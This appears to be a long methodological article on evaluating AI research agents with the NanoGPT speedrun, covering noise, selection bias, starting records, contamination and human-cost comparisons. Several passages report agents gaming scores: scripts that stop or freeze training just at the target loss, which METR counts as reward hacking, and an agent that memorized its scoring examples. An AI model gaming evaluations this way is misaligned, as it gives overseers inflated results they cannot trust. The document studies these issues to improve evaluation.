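An agent's log usually shows the best score so far, which can only improve. Suppose an agent tries many changes that have no effect at all, σ is 0.5 percent, and the agent keeps the version with the best score. On average, that version will appear to be faster by the following amounts:

| Useless changes tried | One run each | Mean of 8 runs each | Mean of 40 runs each |
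|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.8% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 1.3% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| 650 | 1.6% | 0.6% | 0.2% |

GPT-5.5 wrote about 650 versions in METR's study. Real versions are related to each other and many are worse than the baseline, so these figures are only a guide. But with one run per version, selection alone could produce an apparent gain as large as the best one METR confirmed. After a lucky score, the agent may also reject real improvements that fail to beat it.

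The remedy is to score the winning version again, using runs that played no part in choosing it. METR told its agents to explore with few runs and confirm promising versions with eight. Its staff then did at least 40 new runs of every version reported as progress, and of the top three versions for every $500 spent. In these re-runs, the apparent progress of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared.

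If σ is 0.5 percent, 40 runs per version are enough to detect a gain of about 0.3 percent. That is more than enough for total gains of 1 to 1.5 percent, but not for the individual changes that METR estimated at 0.1 or 0.2 percent. Those estimates are also rough, because they came from scores during the run.

*Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026) describes a procedure that uses less compute, for an agent that works on aerospace control problems. The framework first measures the noise by running a fixed baseline on several seeds. It then tests each change on one seed, adds a second only if the first is inconclusive, and re-runs the top few candidates on seeds that the search never used. A gain counts only if it exceeds the noise by a set margin and the solution is feasible on every seed. The feasibility requirement matters when failures are serious, since a good average can hide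 an occasional failure.

Prime Intellect built a margin into its target by requiring a claim to have an eight-run mean below 3.27859 instead of 3.28. A script whose true mean is exactly 3.28 would pass by luck about one time in a thousand. This implies a standard deviation of about 0.0013 per run, close to what the students measured on the timed track. The seeds are fixed, so an agent can't resubmit the same script in the hope of better luck.

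That protection applies to a single claim. An agent that submitted 100 different scripts, all exactly at the target, would have about a 10 percent chance of getting at least one accepted. Because the eight seeds are fixed, an agent could also gradually collect changes that happen to suit them. Running the final script on eight new seeds would guard against both problems.

### Meeting the target and beating the record

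The speedrun's statistical rule tests only whether a new script meets the target loss of 3.28. The students' entry averaged 3.27865 over ten runs, and the *p* ≈ 0.0014 in *modded nanoGPT WR* is consistent with a test of those runs against that target. Testing the same runs against the old script's mean of 3.27941 gives a *p*-value of about 0.2, so they don't establish that the new script reaches a lower loss. The 0.55-second speedup isn't in doubt, because it is several times the timing noise.

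A contributor can also cut a script's running time without finding a better method. If the old script averages a loss of 3.2785 and a shorter version averages 3.2795, the new one ends 0.001 closer to the target, which by itself saves about 0.4 seconds, or half a percent. When gains are near 1 percent, an evaluator should compare the two scripts at equal loss, or at least report how far below the target each one ends.

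OpenAI's Parameter Golf, a competition with a fixed training time, has a stricter rule. According to *record submissions*, a new entry must beat the current record by at least 0.005 nats (the unit of the speedrun's loss) at *p* < 0.01. This keeps out most lucky entries. On the speedrun, though, 0.005 nats corresponds to about 2.7 percent of training time, so an equally strict rule would have blocked most recent records.

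Noise also enters the official times. The speedrun sets a new record time by subtracting the measured difference between the old and new code from the old record, as in the step from 86.10 to 85.58 seconds. This removes the effect of a slow machine but not the noise in the two measurements, and the error carries over to every later record. With ten runs per version and the students' timing noise, each difference has a standard error of about 0.05 seconds. Over 80 records, independent errors would add up to about 0.4 seconds. That hardly matters for the whole history, but it is half a percent of a record near 80 seconds.

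### Changes that fit one target too closely

Some changes hold up in any number of repeat runs and are still worth little. For example, Opus 4.8 made the script stop training once the loss reached the target of 3.28. Every run that reaches the target then ends just below it, so the statistical test is almost certain to pass. An ordinary script stops at a fixed step, so its mean loss needs a safety margin below the target. With ten runs and the students' loss noise, that margin is about 0.0013, which takes around 0.7 percent of the training time to reach. METR estimated the gain from Opus 4.8's change at 0.55 percent, so all of it may come from removing the margin.

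GPT-5.5 stopped updating the feed-forward layers once the loss was within about 0.001 of the target. The maintainer thought freezing parts of a model late in training was reasonable in itself, but that these versions were fitted too closely to the target. METR considers such changes a special case of reward hacking, which means raising a score in a way the task's designers didn't intend.

The optimizer track has a milder example, from Prime Intellect's third session, where the agents planned a longer schedule than they needed. One script scheduled 3,050 steps but reached the target at step 2,920. The score counts only the steps up to the target, so the agents tuned the other settings around that point.

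A timer measures how long one script takes to reach one target on one machine. A maintainer can also judge whether a change will still work after the next contributor alters something else, and whether it would help with other models. The leaderboard rules of nanochat, Karpathy's code for training small models, require a change to be principled enough to work across model depths, "not just tuned for one size", and its code to be readable and not too hacky.

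Evaluators can replace part of the maintainer's judgement with tests. They can move the target to 3.27 without changing the agent's settings and check whether the gain remains. They can also train a larger model with the same changes, or score the trained model on text the agent never had access to.

*Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) shows why unseen data matters. In 12 unsupervised runs, agents built programs to detect and split passages in recordings of Quran recitation. One frontier agent kept its solution general even when this lowered its score, while another pushed its score as high as it could and memorized the examples used for scoring. Each agent behaved the same way in all its runs. Repeating the evaluation on the same examples would have reproduced the second agent's score without revealing the memorization.

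It is unclear how much of the speedrun's progress is brittle in this sense. *measuring the dark energy of ai progress*, a LessWrong post, describes "scale-specific" tricks, such as learning-rate adjustments that work only at one model size, but it finds similar gains at 124 million and 1.5 billion parameters, with slightly larger ones in the small model. That is reassuring about the early records. But the 1.5-billion-parameter test in *Modded-NanoGPT* used a script from October 2024, before nearly all of the small late improvements, so it provides little evidence about tuning in the latest records.

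### What each starting point requires

Wherever the agents start, the evaluator has to control timing and scoring. An agent shouldn't be able to stop the clock, report its own loss, pick the seeds or decide how many runs count. Control over the number of runs is enough by itself to distort a result. If an agent adds runs in ten equal batches, tests at the 5 percent level after each batch and stops at the first significant result, its chance of a false positive rises to about 19 percent.

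In both designs, the evaluator also needs to test the final script afresh and read its changes. When the agent starts from an early record, a few runs are enough for the test because the total gain is so large. Most of the uncertainty then comes from variation between agent runs. Prime Intellect found that two runs of the same model and harness were about 43 steps apart after 100 experiments, and 40 apart after 300,000 output tokens. Timing the final scripts more often doesn't reduce that variation, so the evaluator should spend the money on more agent runs.

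Dozens of repeat runs, a baseline from the same machine and a comparison at equal loss matter mainly near the frontier. A fixed start from a recent record such as #78 needs them as much as a running start does. A run from an old record may also need them later, when the easy gains are gone. The retest that cut 31 steps from Fable 5's result improved it by only about 1 percent, and an evaluator who wants to credit that change has to measure it as carefully as a new record.

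## Comparing agents that started from different records

Suppose one agent cut the training time by 3 percent from the record of December 2025, and a newer agent cut it by 1 percent from the record of December 2026. The percentages don't show which agent is better, because the older record may have been easier to improve. Evaluators who use running starts face this problem whenever the record changes, as do those who move a fixed start forward to avoid contamination.

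An evaluator can rerun the older agent from the new record, compare the two agents' gains as proportions, or work out what people would have charged to produce the same gains.

### Rerunning the older agent

The most direct solution is to rerun the older agent from the new record's script, with the same harness and budget as the newer agent, and compare the two gains. If the older agent gained 3 percent from the old record but gains only 0.6 percent from the new one, the newer agent's 1 percent gain is the better result.

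When two agents started from different records, it is usually safer to rerun the older agent from the newer record than the newer agent from the old record. The newer model was probably trained on the records that followed the old record, while the older model's training data ended earlier.

The linking agent has to make a measurable gain starting from each record. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no gain starting from record #78, so rerunning them can't show whether a later record is even harder to improve. Developers also retire old models, which is a reason to include a model with downloadable weights in every round of tests. The rerun works best if neither the older agent nor a similar one contributed to the new record.

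If a rerun is impossible, the evaluator can chain comparisons through an agent that ran from both records. Suppose agents A and B ran from the old record, and B and C from the new one. Then

gain(C) / gain(A) ≈ [gain(C) / gain(B)] from the new record × [gain(B) / gain(A)] from the old record

This assumes that the ratio between two agents is the same from every record. Errors also accumulate. If two ratios are each uncertain by 30 percent and their errors are independent, their product is uncertain by about 42 percent.

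Two models can serve as a link between METR's July runs and the August runs by Prime Intellect:

| Model | Gain from record #78 | Optimizer track, steps saved in 24 hours | Optimizer track, steps saved in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | About 1% | 56 | 56 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | About 1.5% | 110 | 272 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Not tested | 280 | 564 |

Opus 4.8 outperformed GPT-5.5 in both studies, but by very different ratios. Starting from record #78, it gained 1.5 times as much as GPT-5.5. On the optimizer track, it saved twice as many steps in the first day and almost five times as many in total, partly because its run lasted nearly three times as long.

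Estimates of the missing figure for Fable 5 depend on the method. Multiplying Opus 4.8's 1.5 percent by Fable 5's lead over it gives 3.8 percent with the first-day results and 3.1 percent with the final ones. A straight line through the other two models' final results gives 2.2 percent. None of these estimates is a reliable forecast, because the two studies used different tracks and harnesses and METR ran each model only once. Running Fable 5 from record #78 would be much better evidence, as long as it didn't know the later records.

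### Comparing proportional gains

Without a linking agent, the evaluator needs a common scale. Seconds are a poor choice, since 3 percent of a 160-second record is 4.8 seconds and 3 percent of an 85-second record is only 2.6. Percentages are better, but they don't add up. Two successive cuts of 50 percent make a cut of 75 percent. Logarithms solve this:

gain in log points = 100 · ln(*T*_start / *T*_end)

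Here *T* is the training time. A 1 percent cut is almost exactly 1 log point, a 10 percent cut is 10.5, and a 50 percent cut is 69. The choice between percentages and log points hardly matters near the frontier, where gains are small, but it matters a lot for large gains.

Equal percentage gains represent equal achievements only if 1 percent is equally hard to gain from every starting record. This seems roughly true for part of the speedrun's history. METR found that the average proportional gain per record had stayed steady since January 2025, and that no record between #19 and #82 gained more than 8 percent. In that range, a 3 percent gain is probably a larger achievement than a 1 percent gain, unless agents had already worked on the record that the 1 percent gain started from. Percentage gains from earlier records aren't comparable to these, since importing a single library could cut the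 time by 30 percent.

### What 1 percent costs people

The evaluator can also convert each gain into the human effort it would have required. METR (2026) argued in a July note on measuring model ability that human benchmarks help evaluators generalize to entirely new tasks. They can also help evaluators compare gains on two records that are unequally hard to improve. The speedrun suits this conversion because, as METR noted in April, its long history gives a rough idea of how much human effort went into it.

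METR estimated the price in three steps:

1. Its staff interviewed two prolific contributors, who between them had set 25 of the 82 records up to April 2026. For six of those records, the contributors estimated a total of 142 hours. The six gained 9.8 percent together, so 1 percent took about 14 hours.
2. Claude Opus 4.6 estimated the effort behind every record from the code changes, discussions and logs. The prompt asked how long one experienced engineer would need to get there from the previous record, and warned that finished code hides the failed attempts. The model's average was 13 hours per record, or 10 hours per 1 percent.
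3. On the six records from the interviews, the contributors' total was 1.58 times the model's. METR multiplied all the model's estimates by this factor, which gives about 16 hours per 1 percent.

At $150 an hour, 16 hours cost $2,400, which METR rounds to $2,500.

The estimate is rough. Among the six records, the time needed for a 1 percent gain ranged from about 4 hours for #43, which took its contributor 5 hours and gained 1.3 percent, to 53 hours for #38, which took 16 hours and gained 0.3 percent. The model's estimates also matched the contributors' only weakly. For #46, one contributor reported 40 hours of reading and experiments, but the resulting patch was small and the model estimated about 7 hours. The correction factor has a 95 percent interval of 1.07 to 2.62, which alone puts the price between about $1,600 and $3,900.

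The price is also more likely too low than too high. One contributor reported about 500 hours of thinking and chatting about ideas over the year, which METR didn't count. That is 28 hours for each of that person's 18 records, more than the average of 24 hours reported for the six records. The estimate also leaves out the work behind the papers contributors used and the work of people who tried but never set a record. GPU costs are missing too, but the two contributors spent only $3,000 to $4,000 each on all their records.

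METR puts the total human effort up to April 2026 at around 1,650 hours, or $250,000. The price of 1 percent changed sharply at about record #19:

| Records | Training time | Gain in log points | Human cost | Cost of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| #1 to #19 | 45 minutes → 188.5 seconds | 266 | About $50,000 | About $200 |
| #19 to #82 | 188.5 → 81.18 seconds | 84 | About $200,000 | About $2,500 |

The early records were cheap because contributors mostly brought in techniques that other people had already developed. After record #19 the price stayed level while training became twice as fast, although METR had expected it to rise. METR expresses this with Charles Jones's model of research:

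(d*A*/d*t*) / *A* = *R* · *A*^(−β)

where

- *A* is the training speed;
- *R* is the research effort;
- β measures how quickly further improvements get harder.

Each doubling of the speed multiplies the effort needed for another 1 percent by 2^β. If that effort stays the same, β is about 0. The contributors explained the constant effort by saying that their tools and intuition had improved but there were fewer ideas left to find, and that the two effects roughly cancelled out. METR doubts that this balance would hold over a wider range.

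At these prices, a 10 percent gain is worth about $2,000 of human effort if the agent starts before record #19 and $25,000 if it starts after, so the earlier agent has to gain 12.5 times as much to match the later one. If the first agent in the opening example had started before record #19, its 3 percent gain would be worth $600, while the second agent's 1 percent gain would be worth $2,500 at the later price.

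An evaluator needs both prices to value a run that passes record #19. Suppose an agent starts from record #12, at 302 seconds, and reaches 170 seconds. The first 47 log points, down to 188.5 seconds, are worth about $9,400, and the remaining 10 are worth about $26,000. The evaluator should report the two parts separately because less than a fifth of the gain accounts for nearly three quarters of its value.

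### The expenditure horizon

This way of pricing a gain ignores what the agent spent. People would have charged about $3,750 for Opus 4.8's 1.5 percent gain, but the run had a budget of $10,000. METR's expenditure horizon accounts for the agent's costs. It is the budget at which an agent and people achieve the same improvement from the same record.

To find it, the evaluator plots the agent's confirmed gain against its total spending on model calls and experiments. The evaluator then draws a line for people from the same record, which rises by 1 percent for every $2,500. The agent's curve usually rises quickly and then flattens, so it starts above the human line and later falls below it. The horizon is the budget *x* at the crossing:

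*a*(*x*) = *x* / *c*

Here *a*(*x*) is the agent's gain in percent after spending *x* dollars, and *c* is the human cost of 1 percent.

A record that is hard to improve lowers both curves, so horizons are easier than raw gains to compare across records. In the apple-picking model, earlier agent work still shortens the horizon, so METR's estimates from record #78, which already included some agent work, are probably a little low.

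METR estimated a horizon of $3,300 for Opus 4.8 and $2,300 for GPT-5.5. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no confirmed gain, so their horizons are zero. All of these are small compared with the $250,000 of human effort in the speedrun. Newer models could change this, as The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* points out. For example, Anthropic reports that Opus 5 wastes less effort on dead ends than Opus 4.8, which would lengthen its horizon.

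If AI assistants make contributors' work cheaper, the human line will also move, and an agent's horizon will shrink even though the agent hasn't changed. Ideally, METR would run an experiment measuring people with and without AI help, and it notes that such help has sometimes made people slower.

METR also describes the cost saving, which is what people would have charged for the agent's gain minus what the agent spent, measured at the point where another dollar would buy more improvement from people than from the agent. If an agent gains 1 percent for $1,000 before slowing below the human rate, and people would have charged $2,500 for that gain, the agent has saved $1,500. METR considers this measure closer to the agent's economic value but harder to estimate, because an evaluator has to know the slope of the agent's curve, and the slope is unclear when the curve is made of a few discrete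 improvements.

### How the human price changes the horizon

Because the human price is so uncertain, METR recalculated the two best models' horizons at $1,000 and $10,000 per 1 percent. Dividing each horizon by the price gives the gain at the crossing:

| Human cost of 1% | Opus 4.8, horizon | Opus 4.8, gain there | GPT-5.5, horizon | GPT-5.5, gain there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | 0.12% | $160 | 0.16% |
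| $2,500 | $3,300 | 1.32% | $2,300 | 0.92% |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | 1.44% | $9,400 | 0.94% |

The dollar amounts depend heavily on the price. Raising it from $1,000 to $10,000 makes Opus 4.8's horizon 120 times as long. The $14,400 figure exceeds METR's $10,000 budget for a run, so it presumably relies on extending the curve.

METR describes the models' order as roughly preserved. Opus 4.8 leads at the two higher prices, but GPT-5.5 leads at the lowest. That reversal means little because gains of 0.12 and 0.16 percent are too small to distinguish with 40 runs per version.

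The gain at the crossing is more stable. Between $2,500 and $10,000 it hardly changes for either model, because both curves have nearly flattened. METR similarly concludes in its July note that reporting the raw score at a reasonable budget is enough for flat curves. But if people can gain 1 percent for $1,000, they overtake both agents almost immediately and the gain at the crossing nearly disappears. Evaluators should therefore publish the whole curve, so that readers with a better estimate of what human gains cost can redraw the line.

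When an evaluator compares horizons from two records, an error that affects both human prices equally, such as a wage that is too low, mostly cancels out, but an error in only one price doesn't. The early price of $200 leaves out most of the research that contributors imported, so a comparison between an early and a late record is much less certain than one between two late records.

### When people never overtake the agent

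The horizon is undefined if an agent keeps gaining at least 1 percent for every $2,500, however much it spends, because its curve never falls below the human line. METR expects agents to reach this point eventually. If they did so across all the main parts of AI research, that research would count as automated under many definitions. An evaluator could still compare such agents by how many dollars each one needs to gain 1 percent, which is how METR describes people now.

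A missing crossing may also mean that the run was too short. Suppose an agent's gain grows by 1 percentage point each time its spending doubles from $100. After $10,000, it has gained 6.6 percent, compared with 4 percent for people. People overtake it at about $19,000 because their gain rises in a straight line, which always overtakes a curve that grows by a fixed amount per doubling. METR's newer models improved by a roughly fixed amount per doubling. An evaluator who stops this agent at $10,000 should report the horizon as more than $10,000, not as undefined.

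Fable 5 was still improving on the optimizer track after almost nine days. That run can't be given a horizon from METR's figures because the $2,500 price applies to the timed track.

### The October 2026 record

METR warned that its method works best when progress is fairly smooth. The speedrun met this condition until autumn 2026. In Brunborg's list, the 13 records after #78 cut the time from 85.56 to 67.56 seconds, and the largest single cut was 8.1 percent. The next record cut the time by 41 percent, to 39.9 seconds, and Brunborg's own result then brought it down to 6.7 seconds.

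Brunborg noticed that the server's CPUs were mostly idle during training and used them to build a lookup table. The table covers 37 billion tokens of text and lists which tokens tend to follow each short sequence, or n-gram. The model receives the most common continuations as hints and learns how much weight to give them.

The hints help most with text that appears only a few times, which a language model learns poorly. Brunborg's examples, which include passages from Moby-Dick and The Merchant of Venice, occur one to five times in the 37 billion tokens. On such passages, a model without hints has a loss of 3.4 to 4.6, which means it gives the correct next token a typical probability of 1 to 3 percent. With hints, the loss is 0.03 to 0.19 and the probability is 83 to 97 percent. But most of the overall gain comes from more ordinary text, such as common phrases and advertisements. Because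 the hints supply much of what the model would otherwise have to learn, it reaches the target loss of 3.28 with far less training.

Brunborg calls the result the world record and places it last on the list of records, but a contributor's own announcement doesn't establish that the maintainers accepted it. They would have to decide whether the table fits the rules, which forbid changes to the stream of training text. The table draws on far more text than the model trains on, so they could reasonably decide either way. An evaluator who wants to use the 6.7-second script as the frontier should first check that the official history includes it.

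Brunborg presents the idea as personal work, so the result is not evidence of what an autonomous agent can do, although an AI assistant could have helped with the code or experiments. Earlier records had also used related ideas. Record #62 fed hashed pairs of tokens into the model, and the 39.9-second record used a hashed n-gram table with 84.6 million rows.

### What a sudden jump does to comparisons

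The cut from 39.9 to 6.7 seconds is 178 log points. At $2,500 per log point, it would have taken people about $450,000 of work, or 3,000 hours, which is more than METR's estimate for all human work on the speedrun up to April 2026. Brunborg almost certainly needed far less. If the work took 200 hours, for example, each log point cost about $170, slightly less than in the earliest period.

An average price across the jump would also be misleading. Brunborg's result makes up more than half of the log points gained since record #19, so the average depends mainly on whether the evaluator includes it.

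The jump also raised the known headroom of older records. In July, people had shown that record #78 could be improved by about 7 percent. That figure rose to 53 percent after the 39.9-second record and 92 percent after Brunborg's result. Opus 4.8's same 1.5 percent gain therefore fell from a fifth of the known headroom to about a sixtieth. The long series of small records before the jump had made the task look nearly exhausted when large improvements were still possible.

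An agent that starts from the 6.7-second script also has a very different task. Few people have had time to tune the new method, so the next few percent may be easy to gain. Fixed overhead also matters more, since removing 0.3 seconds of it improves the new script by 4.5 percent and record #78 by only 0.35 percent. A 10 percent gain from the new script may therefore be a smaller achievement than Opus 4.8's 1.5 percent gain from record #78.

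Jumps would also make an agent's horizon unstable. If an agent had discovered the hint table from the 39.9-second record, its horizon at $2,500 per 1 percent would be around $450,000. A second run of the same agent that missed the idea might have a horizon of a few thousand dollars. An average of such results would not be very informative, so the evaluator should report how many runs made a large discovery and how the others did.

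METR's price describes the work between records #19 and #82, so it shouldn't be used to value gains from the 6.7-second script. In the opening example, the older agent's 3 percent gain is worth about $7,500, but the 1 percent gain from the newest script has no known price. To estimate one, people would have to set several more records with the new method and report their hours. Until then, rerunning the older agent from the new script is the only dependable way to rank the two agents.

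## Choosing a starting record for the question at hand

When the frontier jumps, as it did in October 2026, evaluators who use a running start get a new task, and those who use a fixed start have to decide whether the old record is still useful. METR's July 2026 study lists eight conditions for a good test, which help with that decision. Five of them concern the problem:

- it resembles the research that leading AI companies do
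- one well-defined quantity measures success
- progress comes in fairly regular steps
- data exist on how much effort people spent and what it achieved
- improvements are cheap to check.

Two more conditions concern the starting record. It should contain little work by agents, and it should be recent enough that the agent hasn't been exposed to what people found next. The remaining condition is that the developer hasn't trained the model on the problem.

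METR considers resemblance to real research the most important condition. It warns that the other conditions restrict evaluators to simplified problems, where agents may look more useful than they are. In July it judged that the speedrun met most of the conditions. The script trains a model in under two minutes, so checking a claim is cheap, whereas the value of a change to a leading model's pre-training may only be clear after millions of dollars of training. By some measures, the compute needed to train a model as good as GPT-2 has fallen about 700-fold since 2019, which METR takes as a sign that many more improvements remain. Regular progress is the condition that has weakened most since July, because of the two large cuts in autumn 2026.

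### Applying both conditions to the speedrun

METR noted that meeting one of the two conditions on the starting record makes it harder to meet the other. No record strictly meets both for the newer models METR tested.

Record #32, from 11 September 2025, is the first to credit an agent, so #31 is the latest starting record without credited agent work. A model that starts from #31 must have a training cutoff before #32 appeared. GPT-5.5's cutoff, in December 2025, is about three months too late, and Claude Opus 4.8's, in May 2026, is about eight months too late.

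METR's own wording is looser, requiring only that the start not reflect significant optimization by agents. The four agent-credited records up to #78 together reduced the training time by 3.9 log points. The total reduction from #31 to #78 was 62 log points, so these records account for about 6 percent of it. By METR's standard, #78 is a reasonable start, although the agents' true share is probably higher because contributors may have used AI assistants without crediting them.

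Under this looser reading, each model has a suitable starting record, but the record differs by model. For GPT-5.5, it could be one from around the turn of the year, such as #58, which one contributor developed over the Christmas break. That record contains only one improvement credited to an agent. For Opus 4.8, the starting record has to be the one that stood at the end of May 2026 or a later one, and it would contain at least four such improvements. Record #78 is recent enough for GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 but slightly too old for Opus 4.8, so METR had to rely on its memorization probe for that model.

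### Why the window narrows

Under the strict reading, the window for a valid start runs from a model's cutoff to September 2025. The end date is fixed because nobody can add new agent-free records before then, but the cutoff moves later with every new model. Once a developer's cutoffs have passed September 2025, none of its later models will have a valid start on this task.

Under the looser reading, the window depends on how much agent work the evaluator accepts. Agents had contributed 3.9 log points by record #78, so if the limit is 5, merging one more contribution as large as Opus 4.8's 1.5 percent would exceed it. As agents contribute more, they will reach any fixed limit of this kind sooner.

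The choice of starting record also depends on the time between a model's cutoff and its test. METR's July study came about seven months after GPT-5.5's cutoff, which left several months of records to choose from. The gap for Opus 4.8 was about two months, and contributors added no more than two records in that time. For a model that recent, a start safely past the cutoff is therefore almost the same as a running start.

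If the evaluator compares several models, the latest training cutoff among them determines the starting record for all of them. An evaluator who adds a newer model a few months later must either accept some contamination or move the start to a later record and rerun the older models.

### Matching the start to the purpose

Since no start meets every condition, the evaluator has to decide which error would do the most damage to the conclusion.

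| Purpose | Starting record | What else the evaluator needs |
|---|---|---|
| Rank models released around the same time | One shared record, after the latest cutoff if possible | Several runs per model |
| Track one developer's models over time | A frozen record, replaced occasionally | Older models rerun from each new start |
| Judge whether a model has crossed a capability threshold | An old record first, then the current one | A result, fixed in advance, that counts as crossing |
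| Estimate how much agents speed up research | The current record | Data on people working with agents |
| Improve the record itself | The current record | A maintainer's review |

A ranking can still be useful despite some contamination if all the models could have seen roughly the same later records in training. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 have training cutoffs about a month apart, so an evaluator could compare them by starting both from an old record, where gains are large and easy to measure. The evaluator would still have to check whether one model recalls the later records better. Adding Opus 4.8 would make the comparison less fair, because its training data could cover another four months of records.

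Unlike outsiders, a developer that tracks its own models knows every model's exact cutoff and can remove the speedrun's code and discussions from the training data. It can also keep old models available for reruns after retiring them from public use. Without those steps, score increases caused by growing contamination can be mistaken for progress.

When testing for a capability threshold, the more serious error is usually missing a dangerous ability. An old record is a good first test because it leaves plenty of room for improvement and any memory of later records tends to help the agent. An agent that still does badly there is probably not close to the threshold. If it does well, the evaluator can run it from the current record to see how much of its success carries over. Starting with the current record is risky, since a gain of 1 percent there may only mean that large improvements have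 become rare. Evaluators also have to specify the starting record when they define the threshold, because the same percentage gain takes people far more work from a late record than from an early one.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) supports the company's conclusion that its models as of 15 July 2026 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but calls it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anyone who had looked only at METR's speedrun study, also from July, would have seen little reason for an early warning, because it found that autonomous agents had minimal effect on progress. The two findings are compatible because the review drew on extensive non-public data from Anthropic, while the speedrun study tested public models working alone on one small task.

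### Estimating how much agents speed up research

A running start is the natural choice for this question because real research also begins from the best known methods, but the result is harder to turn into a speedup factor. Between March and July 2026, people cut record #78's time by about 7 percent, or roughly 0.3 percent every five days. Opus 4.8 gained 1.5 percent in five days, which suggests four or five times the human rate, but its gains were slowing by the end of the run. If contributors had merged all its changes and otherwise worked as before, they would have gained about 8.5 percent over those months instead of 7, or 1.2 times as much.

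Both figures are crude. The lower one assumes that the agent's changes don't overlap with what people found, and that nobody runs the agent again when a new record gives it more to build on. Both figures leave out people who use agents as assistants. METR expects people and agents together to do better than either alone when people choose well where to use the agent.

METR used much broader evidence to estimate the speedup inside a company. Lorica reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that METR's team spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic. The team reviewed internal model results, training compute, staffing data and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. It concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at roughly twice the previous pace, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI assistance.

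That estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the team analyzed the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers. A speedrun result can add to such an assessment by showing what agents do alone under known conditions, but it can't replace data on how people use them.

If the aim is to improve the record, comparing agents is secondary. *Progress over Points* describes comparisons between models as a means to such improvements, and reports using its NanoGPT environment to lower the record by 3 seconds. A running start is the only sensible choice for this aim, because an improvement to an outdated record is useful only if it also works on the current one.

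### What developers use

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol runs on the timed track used a single H100 GPU for less than a day, according to Prime Intellect. In Anthropic's internal evaluation of automated AI research, the agent's task is to optimize a model on a CPU server. Prime Intellect's comparison lists the hardware for both tests but not the starting record for either.

With a budget as small as OpenAI's, the start also decides how many experiments the agent can run. The official times are for eight GPUs. If one GPU takes eight times as long, and compilation takes no time, a full day allows the following number of complete training runs:

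| Starting record | Time on eight GPUs | Time on one GPU | Complete runs in 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| #1 | 45 minutes | 6 hours | 4 |
| #12 | 302 seconds | 40 minutes | 35 |
| #78 | 85.56 seconds | 11 minutes | 126 |

An agent that starts from record #1 would have to rely almost entirely on what it already knows, because it could test only a handful of ideas in full. From record #78 it could run a real search, but confirming a gain of 1 percent would take a large part of the day. A score from this test is therefore hard to interpret unless the developer also says which record the agent started from.

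Anthropic's task is internal, so models are less likely to have been trained on its solutions. But outsiders can't rerun it or check how much the starting code can be improved.

METR also notes that the system cards for Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 report AI research benchmark results against pass-or-fail thresholds, which are based on the average time people need to reach a certain score. METR prefers to report the size of the improvement, because evaluators can then detect a difference between two models with fewer runs.

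### Using more than one start

Running the same agents from an old record and from the current one gives the evaluator both kinds of evidence. If a model leads from the old start but not from the current one, it may have memorized later records, or it may be better at finding easy improvements. If models with early training cutoffs show the same pattern, memory is unlikely to be the cause.

The main obstacle is cost. At METR's budget of $10,000 per run, testing six models from two starts with three runs each would cost up to $360,000. The evaluator can spend less on runs from the old start, where agents make large gains early.

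Starting agents from several successive records gives more detail than starting them from one. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* has 19 such tasks, but they cover records up to May 2025, which could be in the training data of all current models. An extended version could include records set before and after each model's training cutoff.

Records from 2025 could be in the training data of both GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, most of those from early 2026 could be only in Opus 4.8's, and those from June onwards could be in neither. If Opus 4.8's lead is clearly larger on the early 2026 records than on the earlier and later ones, memorization is a likely reason. This comparison works even though later records are harder, because both models face the same difficulty at each step.

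### Private histories and altered rules

An evaluator could also use a record history that nobody has published. Many companies have code that their engineers have optimized for years, with every change saved. An agent could start from an old version, and the evaluator could compare its result with the engineers' later changes without worrying that the model had read about them.

The results of a test based on a company's own optimization history may be difficult to publish. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. A test of this kind would probably have the same problem, because competitors would like to see the later versions.

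An independent group could instead pay people to create a private history. At METR's price of $2,500 for each 1 percent, 20 log points of late-stage progress would cost about $50,000 in labour, plus GPU time. The group could give agents the starting script and keep the later versions offline. Testing a model on its developer's servers would still send the starting script there, so the test would stay useful for longer if the group had agreements on how developers may use that data.

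Changing the rules takes less work, as the speedrun's optimizer track shows. An agent that remembers the value embeddings from record #14 can't add them on that track, and the 8-bit output layer from #19 doesn't help because it makes each step faster without reducing the number of steps.

Changing the rules removes many specific answers but leaves the general knowledge behind them. An agent that has read about Muon variants can still use that knowledge on the optimizer track. The evaluator also loses part of the human comparison, because the public records and METR's estimate of what they cost apply to the old rules. The evaluator therefore needs at least a few human runs under the new rules to judge whether a gain is large.

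### New problems without a record history

Some evaluators avoid public histories. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tests how well models design experiments and draw conclusions from them, using eight new, unreleased problems. The tested model only plans the experiments, and the same coding agent implements them for every model. Each run ends after 40 hours of H100 time or 120 hours of wall-clock time.

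Sherburn recruited 24 experts, assigned at least two to each problem, and used the best attempt as the human reference. The score is a compute multiplier, so a model that matches the expert with half as much sequential experiment time scores 2. Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest at 2.3, with a 95 percent interval from 1.15 to 4.37, and a run cost about a thirtieth as much as an expert's attempt.

This is a direct comparison under a shared budget, and nobody has published later records that a model could memorize. But the human reference is one good attempt made within a few days, whereas record #78 contains the work of dozens of people over almost two years. A multiplier of 2.3 on a fresh problem is therefore weak evidence of how much the same model could gain from a heavily optimized record.

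The choice of score also changes the trend. The compute multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. Sherburn finds that the models' final performance, by contrast, doubles every 14.6 months with no change in pace. An evaluator who moves to a new kind of task still has to decide whether to report the result at a fixed budget or the budget needed for a fixed result.

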